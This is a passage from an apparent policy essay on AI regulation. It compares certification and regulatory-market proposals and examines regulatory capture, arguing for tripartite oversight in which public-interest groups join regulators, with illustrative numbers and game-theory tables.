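In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, instead propose making oversight compulsory. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a low rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators that could show they achieved them. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry standards leave public decisions to people voters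 cannot remove. They expect competing private regulators to invent better ways of monitoring AI.

| | Ball's certification | Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets |
|---|---|---|
| **What the developer gives up** | Some secrecy, and the freedom to meet only the ordinary standard of care | The freedom to operate without a private regulator |
| **What the public gives up** | The right to sue developers over customers' misuse | Direct control over how regulators work |
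| **How the developer could cheat** | Pick a lax certifier or hide faults from it | Pick a lax regulator or improve only what it measures |
| **How the government could cheat** | Withdraw the protection after seeing the developer's secrets | Use its control of licences to put pressure on a developer it dislikes |

Ball's bargain would not have prevented the FTC's investigation, because the protection does not cover consumer-protection law. It would also weaken a developer's financial reason to be careful. Suppose a safeguard costs €20 million and would prevent an average of €50 million in harm from misuse. A developer that had to compensate every victim would buy it. A certified developer would have no financial reason to do so unless its certifier insisted, so how well the bargain works depends on the certifier's standard. The law should at least remove the protection from a company that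 lied to its certifier.

Both proposals rely on competition between private overseers, and Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Competition is risky when there are few customers. If three private regulators shared five developers, a regulator that failed a developer's model might lose that customer and half its income. Assigning regulators to developers at random, which worked for pollution auditors in Gujarat, would reduce this pressure but also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods.

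Outcomes are also hard to measure when the harm is a rare catastrophe. A regulator whose developers had a 1 percent chance of causing one each year would have about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one. If the annual risk were 0.1 percent, the chance of a clean decade would be 99 percent. A clean record would therefore be little help in judging which regulator was better. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every situation, and their approach looks more promising for common harms such as fraud.

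### How restraint turns into capture

Every promise that reassures developers also takes away something officials could use against a bad developer. Confidentiality can hide favours, and a regulator can use a promise of patience as an excuse for doing nothing, as the New South Wales mines inspectorate did for years.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the conditions that help cooperation also help capture. In the study of 96 Australian regulators, agencies were more cooperative when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors repeatedly visited the same companies, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. AI regulation already meets the first condition, and close supervision would meet the other two. Governments usually guard against corruption by rotating inspectors and narrowing their discretion, but both make it harder to build trust or find sensible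 solutions.

Some sympathy for the company is useful, though. In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, a captured agency gives some weight to the company's payoff as well as its own. Suppose each side scores 4 if both cooperate, 2 in a legal battle, 5 if it exploits the other, and 0 if it is exploited. The table shows what an agency would then do in a single round.

| Weight on the company's interests | Score for harassing a compliant company, instead of 4 | Score for excusing an evasive one, instead of 2 | What the agency does |
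|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 5 | 0 | Is strict with everyone |
| **0.3** | 3.5 | 1.5 | Is lenient with compliant companies and strict with evasive ones |
| **0.5** | 2.5 | 2.5 | Has no reason to punish evasion |

An agency in the middle row behaves as a developer would hope and as the public should want. Keeping it there is hard, because a company that has won some of the agency's sympathy has an interest in winning more.

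### A third party at the table

Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is tripartism, which brings a public-interest group into the relationship. The group sees everything the regulator sees and takes part in negotiations. It can also sue or prosecute a company on the same terms as the regulator, so it can act if officials excuse a serious breach.

This makes capture more expensive. If winning over the agency costs a developer €4 million and brings it €10 million, the developer will pay. If it also has to win over two equally stubborn groups, the cost rises to €12 million, which is more than it would gain. Some activists will not yield at any price. Tripartism also helps when nobody has lobbied at all, because the group will challenge officials who are lenient merely to avoid an argument.

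Australian workplace safety is a partial example. In most states, elected worker representatives gained the right to accompany inspectors, see their reports and seek enforcement. Victoria had about 14,000 of these representatives and 200 government inspectors. In an American programme studied by Joseph Rees, committees of workers and managers usually agreed quickly on how to remove a danger, including ones the rules did not cover. But when workers and managers disagreed, managers sometimes imposed their view.

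Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991) calls its case "purely theoretical" and asks others to find out where tripartism works. These examples suggest it can help when the third party knows the workplace and has some power of its own.

### Who chooses the group, and who watches it

If the government chose the group, it could pick a friendly one. *Tripartism* discusses two alternatives. Political parties could name their preferred groups before an election, or citizens could receive vouchers to give to groups, with the most popular group gaining a seat. Elections would make the choice more democratic, but the group might then change with the government, which would unsettle developers again. Vouchers would avoid this, but the seat might go to a well-known group rather than a more expert one.

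Companies can capture the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition to prevent this. Members can vote out a leader who has grown too close to industry, and another group can compete for the seat. These checks work only if outsiders can see what the group has agreed to.

Developers may worry more about a group that always wants a fight. A union or campaign can gain members from a dramatic confrontation, even one that achieves nothing. Scholz compared American states and found that workplace-safety enforcement was less effective where workers filed more complaints, although poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding groups makes them more combative. In their game, a group does best to attack every company if it cannot tell which ones comply, but with information it can attack only those that cheat. A judge can still reject a weak case.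 They thought weak and disorganised groups were a bigger problem in practice than zealous ones.

For AI, the hardest objection to answer is the need for secrecy. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted all the group's members to have the regulator's information, but sharing it that widely would be reckless if it included a way to steal a model's weights. If each person with access had a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak would be 18 percent with 20 people and 3 percent with three. A few representatives with security clearance could read sensitive files in a secure room and bring any lawsuit before a closed court. Ordinary members would then be less able to tell whether their representatives had been too lenient, so the regulator should publish a summary of each decision and let the representatives record their dissent.

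### Candidates for AI

The EU's scientific panel is the nearest existing body. It can alert the AI Office to a serious risk, and its members have the technical knowledge to challenge a developer. But the Commission chooses them, and they cannot take a company to court.

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR also have the expertise, but they need developers' permission to do much of their work, and a developer could withdraw that permission from a group that sued. A legal right of access would fix this. Safety campaigners and consumer organisations are more independent, provided that their donors do not own shares in the developers, but they would need money to hire engineers. Unions could speak for the employees who see faults first, if enough of them joined.

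Businesses that build on AI models are a less obvious choice. Ayres and Braithwaite thought a private interest could sometimes guard a public one, and suggested that car-rental firms might defend standards for car quality. Hospitals and banks similarly want models that work reliably, and the AI Act already lets companies that build on a model complain about its developer. These businesses would be useful on reliability and security, but might be less helpful if a safety measure delayed a model they wanted, so they should not hold the only seat.

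A government could begin with a narrower power than Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. Two or three cleared representatives from different groups could read incident files and ask a court to make the regulator decide a case it had left open. The regulator would still choose the penalty, which should worry developers less than a private prosecution. If officials kept ignoring serious breaches, legislators could give the groups the right to sue developers directly.
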